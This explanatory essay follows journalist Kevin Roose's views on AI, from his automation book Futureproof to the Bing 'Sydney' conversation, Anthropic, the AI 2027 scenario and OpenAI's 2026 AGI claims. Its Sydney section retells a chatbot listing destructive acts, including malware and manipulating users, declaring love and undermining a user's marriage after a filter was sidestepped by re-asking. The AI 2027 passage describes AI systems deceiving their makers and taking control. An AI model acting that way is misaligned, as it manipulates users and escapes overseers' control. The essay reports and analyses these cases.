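# Kevin Roose's changing views on AI, from Futureproof to The AGI Chronicles

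## Roose's starting point: automation as a human choice

Kevin Roose is an American technology journalist who made his name at The New York Times and now writes mainly about artificial intelligence. He started there as a finance reporter, left for New York magazine and the media company Fusion, and returned in June 2017 as a business columnist (Roush, *Roose joining New York Times as biz columnist*). In October 2022, he and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, launched the weekly Times podcast Hard Fork. In *Leaving The Times*, Roose announced that the show would end in August 2026 and that he and Newton would start their own media company. He now describes himself as a contributing writer at The Atlantic and the co-host, with Newton, of Machine Gods, a twice-weekly podcast made with NPR. His fourth book, The AGI Chronicles, about the race to build artificial general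 intelligence, came out in October 2026.

Any account of Roose's views on AI involves a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though there is no agreed test for it. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive, and a "short" timeline puts it within a few years. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Roose's first book about AI, though, was mostly about work. Random House published Futureproof: 9 Rules for Humans in the Age of Automation in March 2021, about two years before his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot made him a figure in the debate over AI safety.

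### Whose opinion is it?

The best evidence of Roose's own views is what he says in his own voice, in his books, signed columns and podcast remarks. His choice of whom to quote is only weak evidence of what he believes. *The Hidden Automation Agenda of the Davos Elite*, his January 2019 Times column from the World Economic Forum, reposted by ZNetwork, contains both kinds of evidence. In it, the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee predicts that AI will eliminate 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years. Roose also cites more hopeful experts and doesn't say who is right. Later in the column, he writes in his own voice that automating work is "still a choice".

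Roose told the interview show Longform in 2023 that an advantage of podcasting is that hosts can come back to a subject and change their minds, whereas print pieces feel "so permanent". A line from Hard Fork may therefore reflect what he thought that week, while a book is a better guide to the views he was prepared to stand behind.

### How he lost faith in the optimists' story

Technology executives' standard answer to worries about automation is that new machines destroy some jobs but create others, and people end up better off. "I believed in that argument for a long time," Roose said in a 2021 radio interview, Fresh Air's *The Age Of Automation Is Now*.

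History helped change Roose's mind. Jason's *Futureproof*, a reader's page of excerpts from the book, includes Roose's account of what economists call Engels's Pause. After the Industrial Revolution began in the 1760s, British output and profits soared almost at once, but by some estimates real wages took more than fifty years to follow. Roose objects that people don't live "in the aggregate". An optimist can be right about the long run and still offer nothing to someone whose whole career falls inside the pause.

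As a junior reporter, Roose wrote up corporate earnings, and one day a company emailed him about software that did the same thing. He recalled in 2022, on Singularity Radio's *Futureproofing in the Age of Automation*, that he first felt relief at losing the dullest part of his job, then wondered whether he still had a job. He said journalists and other knowledge workers had consoled themselves that automation was a risk for factory workers and delivery drivers, not for them.

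Roose also listened to what executives said when they weren't on a panel. At Davos, the president of the consulting firm Infosys told him that clients who once wanted to cut their work force by 5 to 10 percent now asked why they couldn't manage with 1 percent of it. At a party in San Francisco, a startup founder told Roose he called his factory-planning software the "boomer remover" because it replaced supervisors, who tended to be older and better paid. These stories are good evidence of what some executives wanted, but they can't show how many jobs would be lost.

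Roose drew on economists, particularly for the idea of "so-so automation". Roose (2021), in *The Robots Are Coming for Phil in Accounting*, a Times essay adapted from the book, credits it to Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. They found that for most of the 20th century, industries that automated created new tasks faster than they destroyed old ones, but that since the late 1980s they have destroyed tasks faster than they created them. A highly productive machine puts people out of work but also makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more and firms hire elsewhere. A so-so machine is just good enough to replace the worker and brings few of those benefits. The usual example is the supermarket self-checkout, where shoppers don't buy more groceries or get home much sooner, but the store schedules slightly fewer staff.

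Roose thought offices were filling up with the equivalent. His main example was robotic process automation, software that operates other software, for instance to move customer data from an invoicing program into a database. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told him that a bot costing $10,000 a year could "take out two to four humans".

Roose therefore told Patel, in *The robots are coming for your office*, that anyone worried about jobs "should actually want more sophisticated AI", since only impressive technology would create new industries for displaced workers to join. His concern about AI in the economy of 2021 was largely that it was mediocre, so self-driving trucks bothered him less than back-office software. Acemoglu still fears so-so automation more than the powerful kind, according to Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025). Roose was cautious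 in linking so-so automation to job losses, writing that it "may be related". He was bolder in suggesting that it explains two decades of slow productivity growth, an idea that Mike Jakeman, reviewing the book in strategy+business' *Battling the bots* (2021), found interesting but underexplored.

### No job is robot-proof

Roose argues that no profession is safe from automation, and that asking which ones are safe frames the question badly, because any job is a bundle of tasks, some easy to automate and some hard. In journalism, software can summarize an earnings report but can't investigate corruption at city hall. In medicine, it can scan an X-ray but can't reassure a frightened parent. How a person does a job therefore matters more than which job it is, and two people with the same title may face very different risks.

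People are bad at judging whether automation threatens their own jobs. Roose cites a 2017 Gallup survey in which 73 percent of American adults believed AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 23 percent worried about losing their own. He also collected predictions that overestimated or underestimated what computers would do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 1984, experts assured The Times that computers would never replace travel agents.

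Jobs can also disappear without a machine directly replacing a worker. Roose's example is MYbank, a Chinese lender whose customers apply for a loan in three minutes and whose algorithm approves it in one second, with no human involved. A rival with thousands of loan officers may shrink even if it hasn't automated their work. At other companies, people leave and their managers don't replace them.

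### The suboptimist

Roose called himself a "suboptimist". Jakeman reports that, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 means AI will destroy everything people hold dear, Roose rated his worry about the technology at "a 2 or a 3" and his worry about the people behind it at "an 8.5 or a 9". He thought AI might help cure rare diseases and fix the climate, but he expected many of the executives deploying it to use it to cut payroll.

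Admired Leadership's *Futureproof* (2022), a summary with page references, quotes the book's best-known statement of this view: "There is no looming machine takeover, no army of malevolent robots", "just people, deciding what kind of society we want". Roose's point is that people buy the software, choose which jobs it will do, and decide whether the savings go to workers or shareholders, so different decisions would produce different outcomes. He objected to both optimists and pessimists because he thought they treated technological change as a natural force, like gravity. The executives at Davos did the same when they talked about automation as if it were a hurricane, which suited them because it left nobody responsible.

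The argument is hard to fault for payroll software but weaker for systems that learn, and Roose had already reported on one. In the Fresh Air interview he described how YouTube's recommendation algorithm, with watch time as its main goal, had learned that conspiracy theories and extreme views kept people watching. Nobody at YouTube had designed it to radicalize anyone. He also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, where a badly installed automated system lost $440 million in less than an hour. He advised treating AI "like a chimp army", clever but erratic and in need of close supervision. He knew that machines could do harm nobody had chosen, but he blamed careless humans who had set a bad goal or failed to supervise the system. That explanation would not fit a system that pursued its own aims and evaded its supervisors, and in 2021 he did not expect such a system.

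### Nine rules, and who can follow them

The second half of Futureproof gives nine rules that contradict the conventional advice to study engineering, work longer hours and waste less time. Roose thought that advice trained people to be second-rate machines, competing with real ones that improve every year. He tells readers instead to "leave handprints", meaning to let the human effort in their work show, and to avoid becoming an "endpoint", a person whose job is to take instructions from one machine or carry information between two.

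The first rule is to "be surprising, social, and scarce". Surprising work has irregular conditions and no fixed rules; Roose's example is teaching kindergarten. Social work makes people feel something. Scarce work involves high stakes or rare combinations of skill, such as answering 911 calls. Roose applies the rule to his own accountant, whose small firm was growing even though cheap software does most people's taxes. The accountant is a former stand-up comedian who hires other creative people and pays for them to take improv classes. Clients come back because they enjoy the conversation. Roose told Patel that the way to beat the software was to give people an experience they want, even if someone else is better with tax forms.

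The three qualities protect jobs for different reasons. Roose thought kindergarten teachers were safe because machines couldn't handle the chaos of the classroom, and 911 operators were safe because the public wants a human to answer, even though the technology to replace them already existed. Better AI can weaken the first kind of protection without affecting the second. Some of that weakening happened almost at once. In 2022, after the arrival of GPT-3, which wrote text, and DALL-E 2, which made pictures, Roose admitted on Singularity Radio that he had expected creative workers to have "five or ten years" to prepare. "It turns out we had like 18 months," he said. He still kept the three categories.

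Reviewers who liked the book found it practical, and Kirkus Reviews also called it upbeat. Joshua Krook was more critical in *Robot rules*, a September 2021 piece for Australian Book Review. He accepts much of Roose's diagnosis and agrees that schools should stop pushing everyone towards science and engineering, but he disputes the remedy. Krook argues that Roose puts the burden of an enormous economic shift on individuals, urging Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers to leave endpoint jobs when many of them are poor and need the work to survive. Jakeman, a friendlier reader, was similarly uneasy about advice "given by the privileged and delivered to the fortunate".

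Roose has a partial reply. One of the nine rules calls for "big nets", large public programs that reduce the harm of layoffs, and in interviews he backed a universal basic income and praised Sweden's job councils, which retrain displaced workers and find them new posts. In Willamette Week's *The Pandemic Has Us Hurtling Toward an Era of Automation* (2021), he also said that unions, by demanding a share of the gains from machinery, had done more than the machinery to create the American middle class. Krook's claim that individuals have no agency at all seems too strong given that example, but he is right that the book's emphasis is on individuals. Roose told Patel that he was assuming the government would do little, and wanted people to make their own plans because "I don't think the cavalry are coming." The book's two halves therefore fit together awkwardly, because if people decide how automation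 turns out, executives and owners have most of the say, while most of the rules are for everybody else.

### Was he a sceptic?

In 2021, Roose was sceptical of some of the hype about automation. He told Patel that some of what automation firms sold was closer to "snake oil" than to innovation, and that certain clients had laid people off, then started hiring again when the bots made mistakes. He doubted that companies would keep their promise to retrain the workers they displaced, citing a World Economic Forum estimate that private programs could profitably reskill only one in four. He also advised readers to stop worrying about killer droids.

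Roose, however, expected a great deal to happen, and soon, unlike most sceptics of hype, who think less will happen than the salesmen claim. He told Willamette Week that earlier transformations had taken decades and this one was taking years. In the essay on accounting, he wrote that white-collar automation was arriving so suddenly, and managers were often hiding it so deliberately, that few workers had time to prepare. He distrusted the reassurances and the science fiction, but he did not doubt the disruption. Events soon proved him wrong about creative work, where the change was greater and came sooner than he had expected. He was still using the word "suboptimist" after Hard Fork had launched, according to the notes to *Futureproof*, an episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up.

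## What Roose came to fear: Sydney and the AI safety community

In February 2023, Roose spent two hours talking to a Microsoft chatbot that told him it loved him. The conversation changed what he thought was dangerous about AI. Six months earlier, he had already written a column that drew on the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, forecasters and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

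### The August 2022 column

In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose (2022) described several days of playing with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which he asked for a suburban house shaped like a croissant. He argued more broadly that AI was improving quickly in many fields at once, from predicting protein shapes to writing code, and that few people outside the industry had noticed.

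One of Roose's sources was Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she estimated a 15 percent chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036. The term meant AI that could, for example, eliminate most white-collar knowledge jobs. She later raised that estimate to 35 percent. She told Roose that AI could change things soon, and "that could be really scary".

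Roose didn't adopt her number. He also gave the sceptics' case and told readers, "I'm not asking you to take a side in this debate." In his own voice, he mostly described harms people would cause with the tools, such as flooding the internet with targeted propaganda. He wanted politicians to learn how the systems worked, but not to "start stoking fears of an A.I. apocalypse". He scolded journalists, himself included, for comparing language models to Skynet and HAL 9000, and promised to avoid "hyperbole or Hollywood tropes".

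The media scholar Dave Karpf thought Roose was already overexcited. In a reply the same day, *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, Karpf wrote that technology journalists seemed to have convinced themselves that the future was about to arrive. He conceded that the AI companies, unlike the promoters of Web3 and the metaverse, had real breakthroughs to point to. Roose's main claim, that the systems were improving fast and deserved more attention, has held up well.

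### Two hours with Bing

In early February 2023, Roose wrote that Microsoft's new version of Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had replaced Google as his favorite search engine. On the night of 14 February he tried its chat feature, then open only to a small group of testers. The Times published his account two days later, along with a transcript of roughly 10,000 words. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes the chatbot as having a "split personality", made up of a helpful search assistant and a persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot.

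According to the transcript, Roose began by asking for the chatbot's code name. When it refused, he supplied the name Sydney, since the press had already reported it. He asked how it felt about its rules, and it replied that it felt good about them and wouldn't change any.

Roose then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that a person hides and represses. The chatbot summarized Jung and wrote that it didn't know whether it had a shadow self. Roose suggested what such a self might wish for, including different rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first warned that its reply was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". It then wrote the lines that made the conversation famous, including "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive."

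Roose praised the chatbot's honesty and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer. When he asked what destructive acts would satisfy that self, it wrote a list that then vanished, apparently because a safety filter had caught it. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical and broke no rules, and this time the list stayed up. It included spreading malware and manipulating users into doing illegal or dangerous things. When he pressed for an "ultimate fantasy", the chatbot described a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and the filter removed that answer too. The chatbot asked to change the subject. Roose asked it "as a friend, to keep going", and it called him "pushy or manipulative" and told him to go away.

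After they had reconciled, Roose asked the chatbot about the people who built it. It named an Alice, a Bob and a Carol, gave them surnames and told funny stories about each. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it replied that they used false names with it. He suggested that its makers were probably "scared that you'll become too powerful and betray them". In its next message, the chatbot adopted his phrase and elaborated on it, referring to other AI systems that had betrayed their creators.

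The chatbot declared its love after Roose had spent an hour playing the sympathetic confidant. It had ended a message by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and he had typed "i trust you and i like you!" It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone". It told him that it was Sydney and was in love with him. Nobody had mentioned romance before then, but Roose's claim in the column that the declaration came "out of nowhere" isn't quite right.

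His steering explains less of what Sydney wrote in the second hour. He tried to talk about films and programming languages, and said he was uncomfortable. Sydney's replies kept returning to love, and included the claim that he and his wife didn't love each other. When he asked for help buying a rake, he got sensible advice, followed shortly by another declaration of love.

### What changed in his mind

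Before that night, Roose had thought the biggest problem with chatbots was that they got facts wrong. He now worried that AI would learn to influence its users, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and that it might "perhaps eventually grow capable of carrying out its own dangerous acts". The conversation supports these two fears, of manipulation and of autonomous action, to very different degrees.

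Neither depends on the chatbot having feelings, though much of the early discussion was about whether it did. In *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal*, the law professor Michael Dorf (2023) used the "deeply disturbing" transcript to introduce the question of AI sentience. Roose had rolled his eyes when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, and he wrote that Sydney wasn't either. He thought it was guessing at fitting answers based on a huge library of human writing.

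An obvious objection is that the chatbot was improvising on his prompts. A language model predicts the next words from all the words before them, so after an hour of talk about hidden desires and cruel creators, it will probably produce more of the same. Roose himself suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his dark questions might have made an unhinged answer more likely. He also acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed it "out of its comfort zone" and that most people would use Bing for homework and shopping.

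The objection largely undermines the shadow-self passages as evidence of what the chatbot wanted. It may also explain why the chatbot kept declaring its love, since each declaration became part of the text from which the model produced the next one. But it does much less to answer the worry about manipulation, because a lonely person who reads that his wife doesn't love him can be hurt whether or not there is a motive behind the message. The chatbot made up its love, just as Alice and Bob were made up, which is close to the problem Roose said he no longer put first, but it addressed that love to the person reading.

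Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that he was glad it was happening in the open. He said the length of the chat might have contributed to the chatbot's behaviour, that nearly all other users' chats were shorter and more focused, and that Microsoft might limit chat length. This was a reasonable defence of testing with a small group. Scott's claim that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" is harder to accept, because one journalist found them in an evening by typing questions. Scott also said he didn't know why the chatbot had told Roose it loved him.

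The chatbot's hostile and erratic behavior was a fault in the product rather than a result of Roose's questions about Jung, since other testers had bad experiences without asking them. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, the technology reporter Matt O'Brien described an exchange in which Bing compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Like Roose, O'Brien knew the chatbot couldn't think or feel but still found its hostility unsettling. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called his encounter the most "mind-blowing computer experience" of his life.

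A single transcript can show that a product is capable of something, but not how often it happens. This one also isn't evidence that the persuasion works, since Roose lost some sleep but did nothing the chatbot urged. His second fear has even less support. As he told readers, Bing could talk about hacking but couldn't do it. A list of crimes that a user has asked for three times is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do unasked. Roose was making a forecast on that point, and his wording made that clear.

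Even so, it was a real departure from Futureproof, which had dismissed the idea of a machine takeover. It also came close to breaking his promise about Hollywood tropes. He compared Sydney to a moody teenager trapped in a search engine, and joked that in a film an engineer would now be sprinting to pull the plug.

### Too wild, then too tame

By February 2024, a year later, Roose was complaining that chatbots had too little personality. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he called the Sydney column "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write". Microsoft had quickly put new restrictions on Bing, and other companies had stripped their chatbots of strong personalities. He had heard that engineers at one firm listed not breaking up his marriage as their top priority for a release. It is hard to say how much of the industry's caution was due to him, because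 by his own account the companies also had to worry about regulators, lawsuits and corporate customers who wouldn't tolerate outbursts.

Roose thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, for the public's sake as well as its own. But he found the results dreary. The leading chatbots talked like "obsequious dorks", he wrote, and refused too many requests. He regretted that his column had contributed to the backlash, and rejected the choice between "lawless AI homewreckers and censorious AI drones". He concluded that if people wanted AI to help solve big problems, "we might need to unleash it a little."

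He also noted that chatbots weren't seducing users en masse, designing new bioweapons or carrying out large cyberattacks, as the pessimists had feared. He would hardly have asked for looser AI systems if he had come to see every capable one as a likely catastrophe. He seems to have kept the fear of manipulation while thinking that companies could manage it. On his website, Roose still describes the Sydney piece as having "sparked a global debate about AI safety". He also lists a later article about spending a month with AI companions, which he found "surprisingly good company".

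### Inside Anthropic

The Sydney conversation also helped Roose get access to Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. A few months after the conversation, Anthropic invited him to spend time at its San Francisco headquarters while it prepared to release Claude 2, its rival to ChatGPT. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) reported on several weeks of interviews and meetings there.

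Roose wrote that the staff "were more interested in scaring me" than in giving the sales pitch he had expected. One worker said that worry about AI regularly kept him awake. Another, over lunch, put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade at 20 percent. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer. But Ben Mann, one of the founders, said he was "actually not too concerned". Roose presented all of these as the employees' opinions, often with a joke attached.

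Roose had his own doubts about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training Claude, in which one model follows a written list of principles while a second model checks and corrects it. He called the method clever but said he had "no clue if it works". He also found Claude dull and preachy. He reported the suspicion that AI labs exaggerate the danger of their products as marketing, and he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why a company so frightened of powerful AI was building it.

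Amodei gave him three answers. The first was that researchers can't study the risks of the best models without having them. The second was that some of the advances that make models more dangerous also make them safer, because a model that understands language better can recognize when it is breaking its rules. The third was that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would be left to build it. Roose found the third answer the least convincing. It reminded him of the argument that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one, and it depended on Anthropic's motives surviving competition. The Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang told him that a developer who really believed in the existential risk should stop building more advanced models.

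Roose's conclusion was narrower than his hosts' fears. "Actually, maybe tech could use a little more doomerism," he wrote, and he found the company's anxiety reassuring. His reasons came from the previous decade of social media. He thought more fearful founders might have prevented some of the election interference, destructive algorithms and extremism. In Futureproof, in 2021, he could have made the same case for caution among people who build technology. The case doesn't depend on the chance of extinction being 20 percent or any other particular number.

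Effective altruists liked Roose's article about Anthropic and their movement. *NY Times feature on Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summed it up as "positive on Anthropic". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and its members were among the first to worry about AI wiping out humanity. Roose reported its ties to Anthropic in some detail. Much of the company's early money came from donors close to the movement. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and another Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy also employed Cotra, the forecaster Roose had quoted in 2022, so she and Anthropic, which hosted him in 2023, weren't independent sources of alarm. Both may have been right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it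 would be if they were unconnected.

### Insiders and forecasters

In the August 2022 column, Roose had urged AI engineers to "go around their bosses" and talk to journalists if their companies wouldn't be open about the risks. In June 2024 he reported on a group of current and former OpenAI employees who did roughly that and wanted better protection for people who speak out. The most prominent was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that year and complained of what he called its reckless culture. An insider's warning is good evidence about how a company behaves but weaker evidence about what future AI systems will do, because insiders have to guess about that too.

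Kokotajlo then became a full-time forecaster. In 2021, before OpenAI hired him, he had written an imagined history of the coming years that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls garbled in places but basically reasonable. In April 2025 his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, a company builds AI that can do the work of the best programmers and uses it to automate AI research, which then advances about 25 times as fast. This leads by the end of 2027 to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down for a few months and solves alignment. In the other, which Kokotajlo's team thought more likely, the systems deceive their makers and take control.

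Roose's column, syndicated as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opens with a scene from the scenario in which engineers are "spooked to discover that their models are starting to deceive them". Such deception was the second of his 2023 fears, and someone else had now worked it out in detail. A week later, Kokotajlo appeared on Hard Fork's *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025). The hosts told listeners that the report was science fiction, but also a rigorous attempt to sketch what might happen.

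Roose had called around for reactions before writing, and he put the unfavorable ones to Kokotajlo on air. A prominent AI researcher had taken the scenario for an April Fool's joke. Other critics doubted that AI with superhuman coding ability would quickly become superhuman at everything else, and Roose read from an email on the subject by the MIT economist David Autor, whom he had asked to look for gaps in the argument. Kokotajlo replied that people who found the story outlandish should write their own. He thought any honest account of superintelligence arriving this decade would sound outlandish, though he allowed that progress might stall. Roose was by then convinced that AGI was near, but taking the scenario seriously did not necessarily mean he expected its ending.

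The same caution applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned about superintelligence for decades. In September 2025, he appeared on Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025) to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Yudkowsky argued for shutting down AI development now, long before anyone reaches superintelligence. Roose's columns suggest a different conclusion, since he had taken comfort in a company that was nervous about the powerful AI it built and had asked for chatbots with fewer restrictions. Neither position makes much sense if Yudkowsky is right.

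### His p(doom)

People in the AI safety community often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Roose wrote about the habit in a December 2023 Times column, "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric." Roose himself has no well-documented p(doom). His columns on Sydney, Anthropic and the tamed chatbots don't give one, and the 20 percent in the Anthropic article is the estimate of the employee at lunch. The nearest thing is the "2 or a 3" out of 10 he gave in Futureproof, before Sydney, but that rated how worried he felt, not how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

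## The 2025 argument that AGI is near

Roose was readier to give a date for AGI than a probability of disaster. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) told Times readers on 14 March what he had come to believe about AI. He made four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. AI had already started to beat humans in some fields.
2. At least one company would soon claim to have built AGI.
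3. Arguments over whether it was "real" AGI mostly wouldn't matter.
4. People should start preparing now, even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2036.

His forecast was fairly modest next to AI 2027, which came out three weeks later.

### His grounds

The first of Roose's three reasons was that people inside the industry believed AGI was close. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, he quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI that is "much smarter than humans at almost everything", and reports that companies were already studying whether their models could scheme and deceive.

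The second reason was that the models kept getting better. Earlier chatbots had made up facts and struggled with basic arithmetic. Some of the improvement came from training bigger models on more data, and some came from "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their makers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Software engineers also told Roose that AI now did most of their coding, and that their job was increasingly to supervise it.

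His third reason was that preparing too early costs less than preparing too late.

The insiders' beliefs are the weakest of these. Insiders see new models before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them, but many also profit when investors believe AGI is close. Max Read, a journalist who writes the newsletter Read Max, had raised another problem about a week before the column, in response to a tweet by Roose. He wrote that insiders "have been whispering stuff like this for years" and that even the smartest of them no longer had much credibility on timelines.

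By August, the insiders' mood had changed, and Fortune (2025) was describing a "vibe shift" away from AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Anyone who took the insiders' excitement in March as evidence that AGI was near should have given weight to their cooling off in August. The engineers are better witnesses because they were describing their own daily work rather than making predictions.

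### Does AI already beat humans?

Roose named mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis as fields where AI had started to surpass humans. He could have meant the average person or the best specialists, and the difference mattered a great deal in March 2025.

Read wrote that AI's output had become much more reliable since 2022, and that he used it himself to clean up transcripts. But he doubted people's ability to judge it. He quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on Deep Research, a kind of tool that searches the web and writes a long report. Narayanan thought users were so impressed by the report format that they underestimated how hard it is to check ten pages of facts. Read also believed there was growing evidence that progress was slowing.

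The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the tests. In a 2025 analysis, it cited Roose's column among the claims that big advances are "just around the corner". It argued that benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can answer clear, closed-ended questions, which is poor evidence that the model could cure cancer. It also cited Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks such tests reward obedient students and miss the ability to challenge what one has been taught.

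Read's suspicion that progress was slowing has not held up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle environments meant to test whether a model can reason about unfamiliar situations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 66 percent on the standard setup, up from 7.8 percent for the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. With a more elaborate set of tools, Astra scored 99.9 percent. That gap suggests that a good part of its performance depends on the tools, but the increase from 7.8 to 66 percent is very large even so. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than humans on 96 percent of the levels.

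A result in mathematics is a stronger answer to the AI Now Institute. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI revealed on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The best mathematicians had failed to solve this famous problem, so the model had no known answer to match. Roose's first claim is now true in mathematics, even in the demanding sense. The case is less clear for medical diagnosis, because the evidence there is Astra's record scores on some medical evaluations, which is the sort of evidence the institute distrusts.

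### From useful to intelligent

In a July 2025 reply to his critics on the social network Bluesky, Roose wrote that "you can't be a serious critic" of AI "if you're in denial about how useful it is."

*Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, an angry response to that post in Defector, grants that the sentence is narrowly true, since nobody can be a serious critic of a thing while denying the facts about it. It adds that almost nobody denies AI has some uses. But it argues that Roose was using the word "useful" to put much bigger claims beyond dispute: that the technology really is intelligent, that it is the future, and that the smart move is to adopt it.

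This criticism of the post is mostly fair. A calculator is useful, but that doesn't show whether it is intelligent. The post also doesn't answer a critic like Read, who uses AI and says so. Read had a kinder explanation for the post, telling the Columbia Journalism Review in its *Q&A* (2025) that Roose's replies probably fill up with people calling AI a scam every time he posts about it, so it's easy for him to imagine that this is what scepticism looks like.

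The criticism applies less to the March column, where Roose argued mainly from what AI systems could do compared with people. Only the engineers' testimony was about usefulness.

The Defector essay is mostly about motive. It argues that Roose treats every question as a bet on who will win, and backs the rich and powerful men he thinks will, as he supposedly did with cryptocurrency and NFTs. This is hard to test, and even if true it would show little, because Roose's reasons for writing about a model don't affect whether it can prove a theorem. His record on crypto is more reasonable to bring up. Read wanted a prominent believer in AI to explain why AI would change the world when crypto hadn't. He was right to ask, and results like the September proof are now a large part of the answer.

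### A forecast about a claim

Roose predicted that one or more AI companies would "claim they've created an artificial general intelligence", probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly in 2025. This was a forecast about what companies would say. Their claims could be wrong, and a company could also build AGI and keep it secret.

AGIRecord, a website that logs predictions about AGI, lists the column as a forecast that AGI itself will arrive in 2026. Roose worded his forecast more carefully and did not predict that. But elsewhere in the column he imagines AGI arriving "a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026", so he did expect AGI itself around 2026.

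Technical critics were disputing that expectation. In March 2025, the same month as the column, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers. The AI Now Institute reports that 76 percent of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 84 percent considered the neural network designs behind large models insufficient for it. These results were a serious reason to doubt the date, and they came from a much wider group than the few companies Roose was listening to. Still, a researcher could hold both opinions and expect AGI soon if she thought someone would find what current approaches lack. The survey also has no bearing on whether a company would announce AGI.

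Read told CJR that talk of imminent AGI helps companies raise funds, so a journalist who says AGI is coming is doing Altman a big favor. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time also allowed it to leave their partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Read meant this as a criticism of journalists like Roose, but the same incentive makes Roose's forecast that a company will claim AGI more likely to come true, because one of them will probably claim it early. The incentive also makes such a claim weaker evidence that AGI has arrived.

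### What OpenAI said in September 2026

OpenAI more or less claimed to have reached AGI on 3 September 2026, when it released Astra. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports him saying that when we look back in a few years at when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

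A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Android Authority reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, while The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) interpreted his remarks to mean that Astra qualified.

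Altman's position had been less clear. He once told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then explained a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July 2026, he said he believed "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Gizmodo. Hermes (2026) reports in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* that he then called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the Astra launch.

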